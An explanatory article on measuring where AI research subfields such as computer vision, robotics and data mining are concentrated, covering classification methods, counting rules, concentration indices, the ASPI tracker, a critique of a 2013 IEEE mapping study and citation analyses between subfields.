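# Where AI subfields are concentrated: computer vision, pattern recognition, robotics and data mining across countries, regions and research institutions

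## How a paper is assigned to a subfield and a place, and how concentration is measured

Each subfield of artificial intelligence (AI) has its own problems and usually its own conferences, and the subfields differ in where their researchers work. A country can produce a large share of the world's papers on computer vision but very few of those on robotics. The people who map these differences are mostly economists, policy analysts and bibliometricians (researchers who study science by counting publications), and they work from records of published papers. They have to decide which subfield and place to assign each paper to, how to count a paper that belongs to more than one, and how to measure concentration from the counts. Competent analysts make these decisions differently, and their choices can change which country appears to lead.

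### The subfields

Computer vision is the extraction of information from images and video, such as recognising a face or rebuilding the shape of a room from photographs. Pattern recognition is an older and broader name for sorting data of any kind into classes, including handwritten letters, fingerprints and heartbeats. Robotics is the study of machines that sense and act in the physical world, and it includes much mechanics and control engineering that is not usually called AI. Data mining is the search for regularities in large collections of records, such as which products people buy together. Natural language processing covers translation, question answering and other work on human language. Machine learning, the study of programs that improve with data, supplies methods to all the others.

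AI subfields overlap heavily. A robot that picks up a cup must first find it, usually with a vision model that learned from examples, so one paper may belong to robotics, computer vision and machine learning at once. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, groups papers that cite one another into clusters. One cluster it described in 2021, on visual navigation, was labelled robotics because 53 percent of its papers counted as robotics, compared with 52 percent as vision and 23 percent as language.

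Classifications divide AI into subfields differently. Many AI researchers post their papers on arXiv, a server for preprints (papers made public before peer review, or without it). Its *Category Taxonomy* combines computer vision and pattern recognition in one category and puts data mining under databases. The 2026 version of CSRankings' *Computer Science Rankings*, which ranks computer science departments, lists the society behind KDD, the main data mining conference, under machine learning. It places robotics outside AI, among "interdisciplinary areas" such as computer graphics. *GIANTS* (2026), a machine-learning paper that sorts arXiv's categories into broader domains, puts databases under systems and sound under vision. A data mining paper could therefore count as machine learning, databases or systems, depending on the classification.

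### Deciding which subfield a paper belongs to

The simplest method is to classify papers by conference, so that any paper at a vision conference counts as a vision paper. CSRankings does this, using only a few top conferences for each area. The method is transparent and captures work that specialists respect, but it leaves out a great deal. According to CSRankings' *FAQ*, the ranking includes only professors who can supervise doctoral students in computer science, which excludes company researchers. It includes an area only if at least 50 "R1" institutions have published in it within ten years. R1 is an American category for the most research-intensive US universities, so a subfield that flourished mainly in Asia might not qualify.

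A second method uses the arXiv categories that authors choose for their papers and volunteer editors then check. Authors name one primary category and may cross-post the paper to others, so the size of a subfield depends on whether cross-posts are counted. Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020), in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, found 28,309 papers from 2010 to 2019 with vision as the primary category, and 35,254 with cross-posts included. For robotics the numbers were 5,379 and 7,933. Cross-posts therefore add about a quarter to vision and nearly half to robotics, which suggests that robotics overlaps more with neighbouring fields.

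Most papers never reach arXiv, though, and for those an analyst needs a method that works on titles and abstracts. Keyword search can be used, but its results are poor. Dunham and colleagues tried 100 search terms on arXiv papers and got a precision (the share of selected papers that belong to the field) of 0.76 and a recall (the share of the field's papers that the method finds) of 0.43. The search did best on papers from 2019, the year the team wrote the terms, and steadily worse on each earlier year, because the field's vocabulary had changed. The publisher Elsevier consulted outside experts when it cut 800,000 candidate terms to 797 for its own study, but they could not agree on a common set.

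Dunham and colleagues at CSET took SciBERT, a language model already trained on scientific text, and trained it to predict from a paper's title and abstract which category arXiv's authors and editors had chosen. The classifier could then label papers that had never been on arXiv. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.86 for language, 0.84 for vision, 0.75 for robotics and 0.59 for machine learning. In robotics it missed about a quarter of the papers, and a little over a fifth of those it selected were not about robotics. CSET has since moved to a newer model, and the F1 score for AI as a whole has risen from 0.84 to 0.88.

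Each subfield has its own classifier, and the classifiers run independently, so one paper can receive several labels or none. This suits a field with so much overlap, but it also means that the subfield totals add up to more than the number of papers. CSET's "computer vision" comes from an arXiv category that includes pattern recognition, so the CSET data cannot separate the two. Data mining has no classifier of this kind.

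Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, compared four methods of selecting AI papers from a set of 72 million: keywords, the classifier, citation clusters, and "fields of study", which compares the text of a paper with Wikipedia's text about each field. About 5 million papers counted as AI under at least one method, but only roughly 595,000 did under all four. The US share of the selected papers stayed at 13 or 14 percent, while China's ranged from 35 percent with citation clusters to 44 percent with keywords. Part of the gap probably comes from language, since the keyword list included Chinese terms and the classifier worked only on English text.

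The same team tested the methods on papers from 13 leading AI conferences, all of which a good method should find. Fields of study found 44 percent, keywords 50 percent, citation clusters 76 percent and the classifier 81 percent. The classifier had an advantage because many of those papers were in its training data. It missed some papers, including one from KDD in 2011 with "data mining" in its title.

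Citation clusters pick up relevant work that uses unusual vocabulary, but papers that cite one another do not always share a topic (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024, *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*). The trained classifier is the best of these tools for English-language papers on vision and robotics, but an analyst studying data mining still has to rely on conference lists, keywords or fields of study.

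### From an author's address to a country

A paper's location comes from the affiliation, meaning the university, institute or company that an author names on it. CSET keeps a merged collection of more than 280 million articles, and *Documentation*, from CSET's public data tools arm, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), explains how the team gets from names to places. The software starts with each author and the affiliation exactly as the source recorded it. The same organisation can appear under several names, such as "Google", "Google UK" and "AI Team - Google Research". A matching program reduces the variants to a single name where it can, and looks for that name in the Research Organization Registry (ROR), an open list that gives every research organisation a permanent identifier. The registry entry includes a city, coordinates and a country. The country is enough for national totals,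 while the coordinates let an analyst map papers within any city or regional boundary. If the organisation has no ROR entry, CSET's program infers the country.

These maps show where people worked when they published, regardless of their nationality. In ETO's example, a professor born in Chicago publishes at the University of Texas and then moves to Tokyo. Her earlier papers still count toward the United States, and her later ones count toward Japan.

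Some papers cannot be assigned to a place because data are missing. About 21 percent of the articles in CSET's collection have no author data, and 28 percent of the distinct organisations have no country. Schoeberl and colleagues could not find a country for 35 percent of arXiv papers, compared with 13 percent of papers from the leading conferences. Authors at multinational companies may also name the firm but not the office, which makes their papers harder to place.

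### Whole and fractional counting

Suppose two authors in Texas and one in Tokyo write a paper together. Whole counting gives the United States and Japan one paper each. CSET uses whole counting, and so does its public dashboard, the Research Almanac, whose rules appear in ETO's *Documentation*. Fractional counting splits the paper, giving two thirds to the United States and one third to Japan.

CSET justifies whole counting on the grounds that nobody can observe how much each co-author contributed. Under this method, national shares add up to more than 100 percent, and countries whose researchers have many foreign co-authors look bigger. Fractional shares add up to 100 percent, but the equal split is a convention, so a student who did most of the work gets the same share as a colleague who lent a dataset.

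The rule for counting joint papers can widen or narrow a gap between countries. In CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output*, joint US-Chinese papers made up 28 percent of the United States' highly cited AI papers in 2021 and about 17 percent of China's. Both percentages describe the same papers, so China must have had about 165 highly cited papers for every 100 American ones. Splitting each joint paper evenly between the two countries, and ignoring third countries, lowers the American figure to 86 and China's to about 151, which increases China's lead from 1.65 times to 1.75 times.

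CSRankings also divides credit by the number of authors, but it drops the shares belonging to students and company researchers. To combine several areas, it adds 1 to a department's count in each area and takes the geometric mean (for two areas, the square root of the product). This hides specialisation. A department with 15 papers' worth of credit in vision and none in robotics scores 4 (the square root of 16 × 1), the same as a department with 3 in each (the square root of 4 × 4). To see where robotics is strong, readers have to look at that area alone.

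Work that spans several subfields can also be counted in full in each or divided among them. CSET counts a paper on robot vision in full under both robotics and computer vision. In *Position*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) used CSRankings data to study the workload of AI conferences. They divided people rather than papers, so a professor active in three areas counts as a third of a professor in each.

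### Which papers the database holds

A paper missing from the database cannot be counted under any rule. Schoeberl and colleagues compared three collections and found them quite different.

| Collection | United States | China | European Union | Country unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv preprints | 25% | 9% | 30% | 35% |
| 13 leading AI conferences | 45% | 25% | 20% | 13% |
| CSET's merged collection | 13% | 39% | 14% | 23% |

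The first and third rows cover all the sciences in those collections, including physics and medicine, so some of the contrast reflects subject matter. Still, it is plausible that in AI, too, the American share is larger in collections that are more selective and have a higher proportion of English-language papers.

Web of Science, a commercial database used in many national comparisons, takes about 82 percent of its papers from journals, according to an estimate by Dunham and colleagues. Vision and robotics researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, so the database probably undercounts places that are strong in those subfields. NCSES, the official US statistics agency for science, excludes working papers because they generally lack peer review. It lists its treatment of conference papers and the preference for English among the possible biases in its data. The 2013 IEEE study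 by Yunpeng Li, Liu and Deng used an even narrower source, the records of one engineering society.

The languages a database covers matter most for China's figures. CSET's collection once included China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large Chinese-language database, and CSET's *Counting AI Research* warned that totals with and without it might differ. CSET has since lost access, and the Research Almanac now covers only articles with an English title or abstract, most recently for 2019 to 2024 according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. The 39 percent in the table comes from the older collection, so the difference between it and a current Almanac figure is not reliable evidence of a trend. The latest two years of any such series may also be incomplete, because databases take time to add papers.

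Hung (2025) used fractional counting on OpenAlex, an open database, and found that the combined share of the United States and the European Union in the world's AI publications fell from over 57 percent in 2000 to under 25 percent in 2025. A different way of dividing credit for joint papers could hardly account for a drop of that size, although wider coverage of other countries' journals might account for some of it.

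### Share, concentration and specialisation

Once the papers have labels, places and weights, the calculations are short. The world share of a country in a subfield is:

world share = the country's papers in the subfield ÷ the world's papers in the subfield

Concentration describes the subfield as a whole, and asks how much of it comes from a few places. One measure adds up the shares of the top *k* places, for instance the top three or the top ten. Another, the Herfindahl index, squares every place's share and adds the squares:

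H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first place's share as a fraction, s₂ the second's, and so on through all *n* places. The index is 1 if a single place produces everything and 1/*n* if all places produce the same amount. Squaring gives the big producers extra weight. The inverse, 1 ÷ H, is the number of equally large places that would give the same concentration.

The specialisation index describes one country in one subfield:

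specialisation index = (the country's papers in the subfield ÷ all the country's papers) ÷ (the world's papers in the subfield ÷ all the world's papers)

A ratio above 1 means the country devotes a larger share of its research effort to the subfield than the world does. Economists call the same ratio revealed comparative advantage and use it to identify the goods a country is unusually good at exporting.

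World share and specialisation are different measures. In an invented example, the world has 10,000 AI papers, of which 3,000 are in vision and 1,000 in robotics, and each paper belongs to one country and one subfield. Country A has 4,000 papers, 1,600 of them in vision, so its world share in vision is 1,600 ÷ 3,000, or 53 percent. Vision makes up 40 percent of A's papers and 30 percent of the world's, and dividing the first figure by the second gives a specialisation index of 1.33. Country B has 300 papers, 90 of them in robotics, which is 9 percent of the world's robotics papers. But robotics makes up 30 percent of B's papers and 10 percent of the world's, so B's index in robotics is 3. World share is more useful to a student looking for the most vision laboratories, while the index is more useful to someone who wants to know which subfields B's universities focus on unusually heavily.

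Concentration in vision depends on how the other 1,400 papers are divided among countries. If seven countries write 200 each, the top three countries hold 67 percent and the Herfindahl index is 0.32, about what it would be if three countries shared the field equally. If analysts merge three of the seven into a bloc, as they often do with the European Union, the index rises to 0.34 even though the papers come from the same places.

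The larger a country's share of the world's papers, the lower its maximum specialisation index. Country A writes 40 percent of the world's papers, so its index in vision could not exceed 2.5 even if it wrote every vision paper. Country B could reach 10 in robotics by publishing only robotics papers. Small countries are therefore common at the top of any ranking by this index, some of them by chance. A country with 30 papers would have three in robotics at the world average. If one group writes three more than that, so that six of the country's 30 papers are in robotics, the index doubles to 2. A sensible ranking includes only countries with a minimum number of papers.

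The specialisation index has the advantage of changing less than the share when a database misses some of a country's papers. If a database misses half of country A's papers in every subfield, perhaps because they are in a language it does not cover, A's measured share of world vision papers falls from 53 percent to 36 percent. Its specialisation index only moves from 1.33 to 1.45, because A's vision papers and its total papers are both halved and the ratio between them stays the same. The index is therefore the safer measure for a country whose papers the databases undercount, such as China, so long as the missing papers are spread evenly over the subfields. If Chinese vision researchers write in English more often than Chinese roboticists do, the index is distorted too.

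### The ASPI tracker

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, publishes a Critical Technology Tracker that governments and newspapers often cite. The tracker counts only high-impact papers, which ASPI's *Methodology* (2024) defines as the top 10 percent by citations among Web of Science papers from the same year. ASPI divides the credit for each paper among its authors, then divides each author's share among their affiliations. On a paper with five authors, each gets 20 percent, and an author who lists two institutions passes 10 percent to each. The tracker's categories are technologies chosen for their strategic interest, and they match academic subfields only loosely. ASPI added computer vision as a category in December 2025, according to *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025) on its commentary site, The Strategist.

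ASPI also rates each technology for "technology monopoly risk", which measures how concentrated expertise is in one country. The rating is medium if the leading country produces at least twice as much high-impact research as the runner-up and hosts at least five of the world's top ten institutions in that technology. It is high if the country produces at least three times as much and hosts at least eight of the ten. Otherwise it is low. Because both conditions must hold, a country with 3.5 times the output of its nearest rival but only four of the top ten institutions gets a low rating. In the 2026 update, The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* put China at high risk of a monopoly in 41 of 74 technologies.

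ASPI's rating measures something narrower than concentration. If two countries each hold 45 percent of the research in a technology and ten others hold 1 percent each, the Herfindahl index is 0.41, which is very concentrated, but ASPI's rating is low because neither country leads the other. If the leader instead holds 30 percent and seven rivals hold 10 percent each, the index is only 0.16, but the leader has three times the share of any rival. If it also has eight of the top ten institutions, ASPI's rating is high. The institutional condition also depends on how institutions are counted. In 2024 ASPI split the University of California into its separate campuses and merged several US health institutes into one. Splitting or merging institutions can change how many of the top ten a country has.

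ASPI and CSET made essentially the same comparison but found different leaders. For highly cited papers from 2018 to 2022, ASPI found China ahead of the United States in machine learning and the two about level in natural language processing. CSET found the United States ahead in both, even though China led in AI as a whole. CSET lists four differences in method: it used its merged collection where ASPI used Web of Science, fields of study where ASPI used keywords, whole counting where ASPI used fractional counting, and citation rankings within each subject where ASPI ranked papers within its own set of technologies. Because the methods differed in all four ways at once, the comparison cannot show which differences explain the conflicting results.

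## The 2013 study that mapped AI fields from IEEE records

In November 2013, Li, Liu and Deng of Southwest University in Chongqing, China, posted *A brief network analysis of Artificial Intelligence publication*, a short preprint that mapped AI and its neighbouring fields across the world's universities and companies. They took their data from IEEE Xplore, the online library of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). They concluded that the same institutions led in data mining, computer vision and pattern recognition, and that those fields must therefore interact strongly. In their data, most of the activity in robotics and electronic engineering was instead in a few places.

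The preprint is clearly a draft, with two empty sections and several results marked "to be added". It is also out of date. The papers it covers run from 1940 to October 2013, and deep learning, which has since taken over most of AI, is one of the last entries on its timeline.

### From a search to a map

The team searched titles and keywords for "AI", "data mining", "natural language processing" and their synonyms. On 15 October 2013, the search returned 610,051 of the 3,563,516 records in Xplore, about one in six. The search was very broad. By comparison, *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* (2020) covered 20 years of AI research with 7,414 publications from Web of Science. The thousand most common keywords in the IEEE set include "induction motors", "power transmission lines" and "soil", so many of the papers were probably ordinary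 engineering that used some AI technique.

The search terms also favoured some fields over others. A data mining paper qualified automatically, but one on vision or robotics qualified only if its title or keywords also matched "AI" or one of the synonyms, which Li and colleagues do not list.

The team standardised organisations' names by replacing punctuation with blanks, deleting "the" and "at", and spelling out abbreviations that occurred at least ten times, such as "Univ." for "University". They also changed the word order of names, so "University of California" became "California University". They then added a city to each name and treated every site as a separate organisation. An organisation's most common city always counted as a site, and another city counted if it occurred more than five times and more than 3 percent as often as the most common one.

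This produced 29,820 organisations, 2,105 of them in the United States. The team looked up the American ones in Google Maps and compared the rest with a list of 257,495 cities, which left 14,422 without a position. Searching for city names inside the organisations' names located another 1,350, and Google located 6,546 more. That leaves about 6,500 organisations unmapped, more than a fifth of the total and most of them outside the United States.

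To build the co-author network, the team linked every two people who wrote a paper together, so a paper with four authors produced six links. If two people wrote together again, their existing link was given more weight. The network had 662,762 authors and 4,954,982 links. Replacing authors with their organisations reduced it to 29,820 organisations and 486,120 links.

For this last step, the records gave only one affiliation per paper, which the team assigned to the first author, and they do not explain how they placed the co-authors. Presumably co-authors got their affiliations from other papers on which they were first author, in which case senior researchers would be the hardest to place, because they often put their students' names first. Li and colleagues also do not describe any way of telling apart two authors with the same name. This matters most for Chinese names, because many different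 ones are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet. It could partly explain why they found much bigger research groups in China and Singapore than in the United States, a result they promised to explain "in the next version".

### Eight fields from a thousand keywords

To divide the papers into fields, the team took the 1,000 most common keywords and linked any two that appeared on the same paper, giving more weight to pairs that appeared together often. They then grouped the keywords with a "random walk algorithm". They do not name the algorithm, but the description fits Walktrap, which Pons and Latapy proposed in *Computing communities in large networks using random walks*.

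Walktrap groups keywords using short random walks, in which each step goes from one keyword to a randomly chosen linked keyword. The walks tend to get trapped in tightly linked groups, so two keywords probably belong together if short walks from each end up in much the same places. The walks have to be short because after many steps, the chance of being at a given keyword depends only on how many links it has, not on where the walk began. The program merges the most similar keywords, then the resulting groups, until one tree joins everything. An analyst cuts the tree at some level to get separate groups.

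Li and colleagues divided their keywords into 50 groups, sorted the groups by hand into eight fields, and corrected the field assigned to 65 keywords. Three of the fields were data mining, computer vision and robots. A fourth, pattern recognition, included borderline topics such as handwriting recognition, which could equally have been placed in computer vision. "Other fields of machine learning" covered general methods such as neural networks. Electronic engineering was mainly microelectronics and communication, and "other fields of computer science" was mainly computer architecture and programming. The eighth field, applications, covered industrial and commercial products.

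Each paper was then worth one unit, which the team divided among the fields in proportion to its keywords:

share of a field = the paper's keywords in that field ÷ the paper's keywords among the 1,000

In the study's example, three of a paper's ten keywords belong to pattern recognition, two belong to data mining, and five are not among the 1,000 monitored keywords. The paper counts as 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 pattern recognition and 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 data mining. The five unmonitored keywords have no effect, even if all of them concern robot arms. An author's activity in a field is the sum of these shares across all the author's papers, and the team scored institutions, cities and countries by "similar processes".

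The method is sensible in principle, but the 1,000 monitored keywords accounted for only 20.67 percent of all keyword uses in the data. The average paper had about 11 keywords, only two or three of them monitored, so a single keyword could move a third or half of a paper from one field to another.

Some of the 1,000 words were also wrong, including "gold", "helium" and "sun". IEEE assigns many of its subject terms by software. According to *Case Study*, a page by Access Innovations, which supplied the software, the phrase "the gold standard" may lead the program to suggest "Gold", the chemical element. Editors reviewed 15,000 to 20,000 of the 180,000 articles that the software indexed each year. The same process may explain why "educational institutions" was so common among the keywords of 2009 to 2013. Li and colleagues attributed this to the fashion for online university courses. But it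 seems at least as likely that the software picked up the term from authors' university addresses, because it worked partly from text extracted from PDF files.

The team reported 542,048 undirected links among the 1,000 keywords, which is impossible because 1,000 keywords can form only 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2). They compared their figure with a maximum of 999,000, which counts each pair in both directions, so they probably counted each link twice too. If so, the true number is 271,024, and their statement that 54 percent of all possible links were present is still correct. The author network does not seem to have the same error, since its total weight is 7,133,757, an odd number, and double counting would have produced an even one.

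The 54 percent is more of a concern than the slip, because Pons and Latapy designed their method for networks in which most pairs have no link. Here more than half of the pairs were linked, so a link alone was weak evidence that two keywords belonged together, and the grouping must have depended on the weights of the links.

### What the maps showed

Most of the researchers were in the United States, China, Japan and a few European countries, mainly Britain, Germany and France. Brazil, Singapore, India and Australia were also very active. The United States and China were the leading partners in international collaboration, while Japan had stronger ties with the United States and Europe than with neighboring China.

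Li and colleagues found that the leading institutions were "quite consistent" across data mining, vision, pattern recognition and the rest of machine learning. The most active were in the United States, China, Singapore and the United Kingdom. In the United States and England, activity was highest in vision, lower in pattern recognition and lowest in data mining, while in China and Singapore the order was reversed.

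Robotics was concentrated in the United States, especially the north-east, and in Japan. The United States also led in electronic engineering, where Californian institutions stood out. California was also very strong at combining AI with industrial and commercial products, though later evidence on the state's companies is a better test of this last finding.

"California University" ranked first among universities, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing and Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Tsinghua was competitive in almost every field except robotics and electronic engineering. Carnegie Mellon was stronger in robotics than all the University of California's campuses combined, which probably accounts for part of the north-eastern cluster. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ranked 20th, but Li and colleagues suspected that counting papers had placed it too low.

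The study also fitted a curve to the number of papers per year. As printed, the formula makes output grow 2.7-fold every year, which would give an impossibly large number of papers for 2013. If the formula should read 1.156 raised to the power of (year − 1935.6), output grew by 15.6 percent a year and reached about 75,000 papers in 2013. The yearly figures then add up to roughly 550,000, fairly close to the 610,051 in the data, so this is almost certainly the intended formula. By this formula, more than half of the papers came from the last five years, so although the maps cover 73 years, they mostly show where people worked around 2010.

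### How reliable the findings are

Li and colleagues printed one world map for each field and described what they saw, but did not give any country's or institution's share of a field. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the United States was 5 percent or 50 percent more active in computer vision than in data mining, or how much overlap they meant by "quite consistent".

The researchers acknowledged that quantity outweighed quality in their data, since they had no citations and every paper counted the same. In their abstract, they propose to address this by looking for key positions in the co-author network instead of merely counting papers. However, "coreness", a measure of how central each author is to the network, is among the results "to be added", and the activity scores are based on numbers of papers.

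Using a single publisher is a problem because publishers do not cover the subfields equally. IEEE publishes the proceedings of major vision and robotics conferences, including CVPR and ICRA, while the Association for Computing Machinery publishes those of the data mining conference KDD. An American group that sent its best data mining work to KDD and its best vision work to CVPR would look like a vision group in Xplore. This difference in coverage alone could produce the order that Li and colleagues found in the United States and England.

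It would not explain the opposite order in China and Singapore, but IEEE's conferences might. Around 2010, many of them accepted large numbers of papers from China, some of very poor quality. Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research, searched the abstracts of one 2011 conference on e-business and e-government for the word "retraction" and got 1,281 results. Teschler reported in the trade magazine Design World that IEEE had retracted more than 7,300 abstracts, mostly from conferences held between 2009 and 2011 and mostly by authors in China. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) has since counted 10,094 IEEE retractions, 98.4 percent of them conference papers. Authors in China were involved in 91.6 percent of the retractions but 25.9 percent of IEEE's publications.

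The retractions were too few to change the maps much. Even if all 7,300 abstracts had been among the 610,051 records, they would have made up only 1.2 percent. They matter more as a sign of how easy it was to get a paper into some of these conferences, because a method that weights every paper equally favours whoever publishes there most. If such conferences leaned towards data mining and business topics, as the e-business example suggests, they would have raised China's figure for data mining in particular. The contrast between East and West could easily be an effect of what IEEE published.

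The University of California's first place in the university ranking is also uncertain. Many authors had written "University of California" without naming a campus, so the team could not separate Berkeley from Los Angeles or San Diego, and compared a system of ten campuses with single universities. The team acknowledged this and noted that Tsinghua would rank first if the system were not counted as one university. The problem affects the findings for the state as a whole less, because all the campuses are in California.

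The robotics result is probably the most trustworthy. IEEE covered robotics well, and Carnegie Mellon's lead over the entire University of California is hard to attribute to a quirk in how institutions were named, since merging the campuses favoured California. *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things*, which used a different database, gives some support for the general location. It found American AI co-authors concentrated in the eastern states, with Pittsburgh among the most cited cities further inland, although this finding was for AI as a whole, not robotics.

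### Do shared institutions mean that fields interact?

Li and colleagues took the overlap among the leading institutions in data mining, vision and pattern recognition as "implying a strong interaction" between the communities. This is plausible, since people who work in the same building can share students, equipment and ideas. But even if the overlap is real, it is weak evidence of interaction without an estimate of how large it would have been without any interaction.

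van Eck and Waltman (2009), in *How to Normalize Co-Occurrence Data?*, explain the problem with words. Suppose that two words each occur in 300 of 1,000 documents and that 90 documents contain both. The overlap looks substantial, at 30 percent of each word's documents. Yet if the words had nothing to do with each other, one would expect them to meet in 30 percent of 30 percent of the documents, which is 9 percent, or exactly 90. Now take two rarer words that occur in 20 documents each and meet in six. The overlap is again 30 percent, but chance would produce only 0.4 such documents, so these words meet 15 times more often than expected. Common things often turn up together simply because they are common.

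Large universities are common in this sense because they appear in almost every field. *The Scalability, Efficiency and Complexity of Universities and Colleges* (2019), a study of American higher education, found that research universities "diversify into more activities with size". A university with a hundred computer scientists is likely to have some in vision and some in data mining, whether or not they collaborate.

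A hypothetical example shows how much institution size alone can increase the overlap between two fields. Of 1,000 institutions, 100 are active in vision and 100 in data mining. If every institution were equally likely to be active in each field, about ten would be active in both. If only the 200 largest have the resources for either field, and the two fields are still independent within that group, the expected number is 100 × 100 ÷ 200 = 50. That is half of the vision institutions and five times as many as in the first case, even if researchers in the two fields never use each other's work.

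Size alone cannot explain this, because then the robotics map would look like the others and Tsinghua would be strong in robotics too. Robotics needs workshops and expensive machines, while a large university can start a group in computer vision, pattern recognition or data mining with computers and data. That lower cost may be why the same institutions are strong in all three.

The method itself also created some overlap. The paper that counted as 0.6 pattern recognition and 0.4 data mining put its institution on both maps. Such a paper may well reflect real interaction between the fields, but the maps do not distinguish it from two unrelated papers from the same institution. Showing interaction requires evidence about the research itself, such as whether papers in one field cite papers in the other more often than expected by chance.

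## How strongly the subfields interact

Two research fields can share institutions, authors, citations or methods, and sharing one does not guarantee sharing the others. A university may employ vision and data mining researchers who never meet. A researcher may publish in both fields. Researchers in one field may cite papers from the other, which suggests they use its results or at least know of them. Both fields may also use the same methods, such as neural networks, without having learned them from each other. The 2013 IEEE study inferred a strong interaction between data mining, vision and pattern recognition from shared institutions, which are the weakest evidence of the four.

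Large universities are active in almost every field, so shared institutions are a sign of interaction between subfields only if the overlap is greater than size alone would produce. Citation analysts make the same kind of comparison when they divide the number of citations from one field to another by the number expected by chance.

Citation analysts make the same kind of comparison. They divide the number of citations from one field to another by the number they would expect by chance.

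### Citations among five fields

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, did this for five branches of AI. They work at the Communication University of China in Beijing and did not write the 2013 study. Their study covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences chosen from CSRankings. They used DBLP, an index of computer science publications, to list the papers from 2000 to mid-2024. After removing workshop papers, posters and short papers, they looked up the references and citations of the rest in OpenAlex.

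General AI has 24,248 papers from two broad conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. Vision has 28,934 from CVPR, ECCV and ICCV, and machine learning has 23,135 from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The study reports 7,280 papers for language, from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, and 23,025 for the web and information retrieval (finding relevant documents), from SIGIR and WWW. The last two numbers were almost certainly swapped, because the language conferences are much larger.

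The expected number of citations from one field to another depends on the size of both:

expected citations = (papers in the citing field ÷ all papers) × (papers in the cited field ÷ all papers) × all citations

The observed-to-expected citation ratio is the actual number of citations from one subfield to another, divided by the number expected if citations were spread at random across papers. For example, if a set of 1,000 papers had 300 on vision and 200 on machine learning, and the papers cited one another 10,000 times, the expected number of citations from vision to machine learning would be 0.3 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 600. If the actual number were 660, the ratio would be 1.1, slightly above chance.

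Over the whole period, vision papers cited other vision papers 5.3 times as often as expected. The ratio was 4.6 within language and 4.4 within web and retrieval. Vision was the only field that cited another field more often than expected, citing machine learning at 1.1 times the expected rate. Machine learning papers cited each of the other fields at 0.3 times the expected rate or less. Li, Jin and colleagues suggest that machine learning researchers draw more on statistics, which received about 30 percent of their citations to outside disciplines.

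The team also compared five-year periods and found that the ratio from vision to machine learning rose from 0.8 to 1.3 and the ratio from language to machine learning from 0.6 to 1.1, so both ended above chance. Language and web research cited each other at a steady rate of more than 0.5. This connection is old. Citations from language research to information retrieval declined in the 1980s but returned to their earlier highs in the 1990s, according to *We are Who We Cite* (2023).

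Papers in most fields came to cite their own field less. The self-citation ratio fell from 2.0 to 0.4 in general AI but rose from 4.1 to 6.2 in vision. Li, Jin and colleagues interpret the declines as a sign that the fields have become more open to one another. That may be true of some fields, but general AI is a poor example because AAAI and IJCAI accept papers on every branch of AI. Four of the five most cited papers that the study counts as general AI are about images. The ratio of 0.4 probably means that people who publish at general conferences mostly cite papers from specialist ones.

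### Why the baseline matters

The formula assumes that every field makes and receives citations at the same rate. If vision papers have longer reference lists, all of vision's ratios go up, whatever its researchers prefer to cite. Suppose the 300 vision papers in the invented example each cite 20 papers chosen at random, for a total of 6,000 citations. A fifth of the papers are in machine learning, so they would receive a fifth of these citations, or 1,200. The ratio would be 1,200 ÷ 600 = 2, even though the vision researchers had no preference for machine learning.

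Li, Jin and colleagues describe a baseline that would avoid this problem by holding constant the total number of citations each field makes and receives. But the formula they print uses numbers of papers, and their results suggest they used that formula. With the baseline they describe, a ratio of 5.3 would be possible only if vision made and received less than a fifth of all citations, which is implausible for the largest and most influential of the five fields.

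This casts doubt on the main finding about links between fields. Vision accounted for 27.1 percent of the papers, so a ratio of 5.3 means that citations from vision to vision made up 39 percent of all citations (5.3 × 0.271 × 0.271). Vision papers must therefore have made far more citations than average. The ratios also imply that for every 100 times they cited vision, they cited machine learning only about 17 times. Machine learning thus received at most 14 percent of vision's citations, although it accounted for 22 percent of the papers. That is at most 0.66 times the share expected if vision papers cited at random.

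Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Research Evolve?*, used a baseline that allows for this. They studied 138,049 citations among 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024. The language and vision papers came from several conferences each, but the machine learning papers came only from NeurIPS. The baseline is where each field's citations would have gone if its researchers had picked papers at random. The table shows the ratios of actual to expected citations for 2022 to 2024, with each cited field's share of the citing field's citations in brackets.

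| Citing field | To language | To machine learning | To vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1.99 (82%) | about 0.56 (16%) | 0.06 (2%) |
| Machine learning | 0.38 (16%) | 2.26 (65%) | 0.65 (19%) |
| Vision | 0.11 (5%) | 1.12 (32%) | 2.12 (64%) |

Each percentage is a ratio multiplied by the cited field's share of the papers. The ratio from language to machine learning is the value that makes the first row add up to 100 percent.

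The link from vision to machine learning is again the only one between fields that exceeds chance. Its value of 1.12 is close to the earlier 1.1 partly by coincidence, because the baselines differ. In these data, about a third of vision's citations went to machine learning, compared with at most a seventh in the five-subfield study. Some of that difference must come from the studies' different dates, because vision's use of machine learning grew over time.

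The way OpenAlex counts citations may explain more of it. The database keeps separate records for the preprint and conference versions of a paper, and authors often cite the preprint. Li, Jin and colleagues found that *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer neural network, had 206,819 citations in Google Scholar but only 6,466 in OpenAlex. If OpenAlex missed many citations to machine learning papers in this way, the five-subfield study would underestimate how much vision depends on machine learning.

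The direction of the link between vision and machine learning is more certain than its strength. In the five-subfield study, vision papers cited machine learning at least 3.7 times as often as the reverse (1.1 ÷ 0.3). In the data from Muntakim and colleagues, 32 percent of vision's citations went to machine learning, and 19 percent of machine learning's went to vision.

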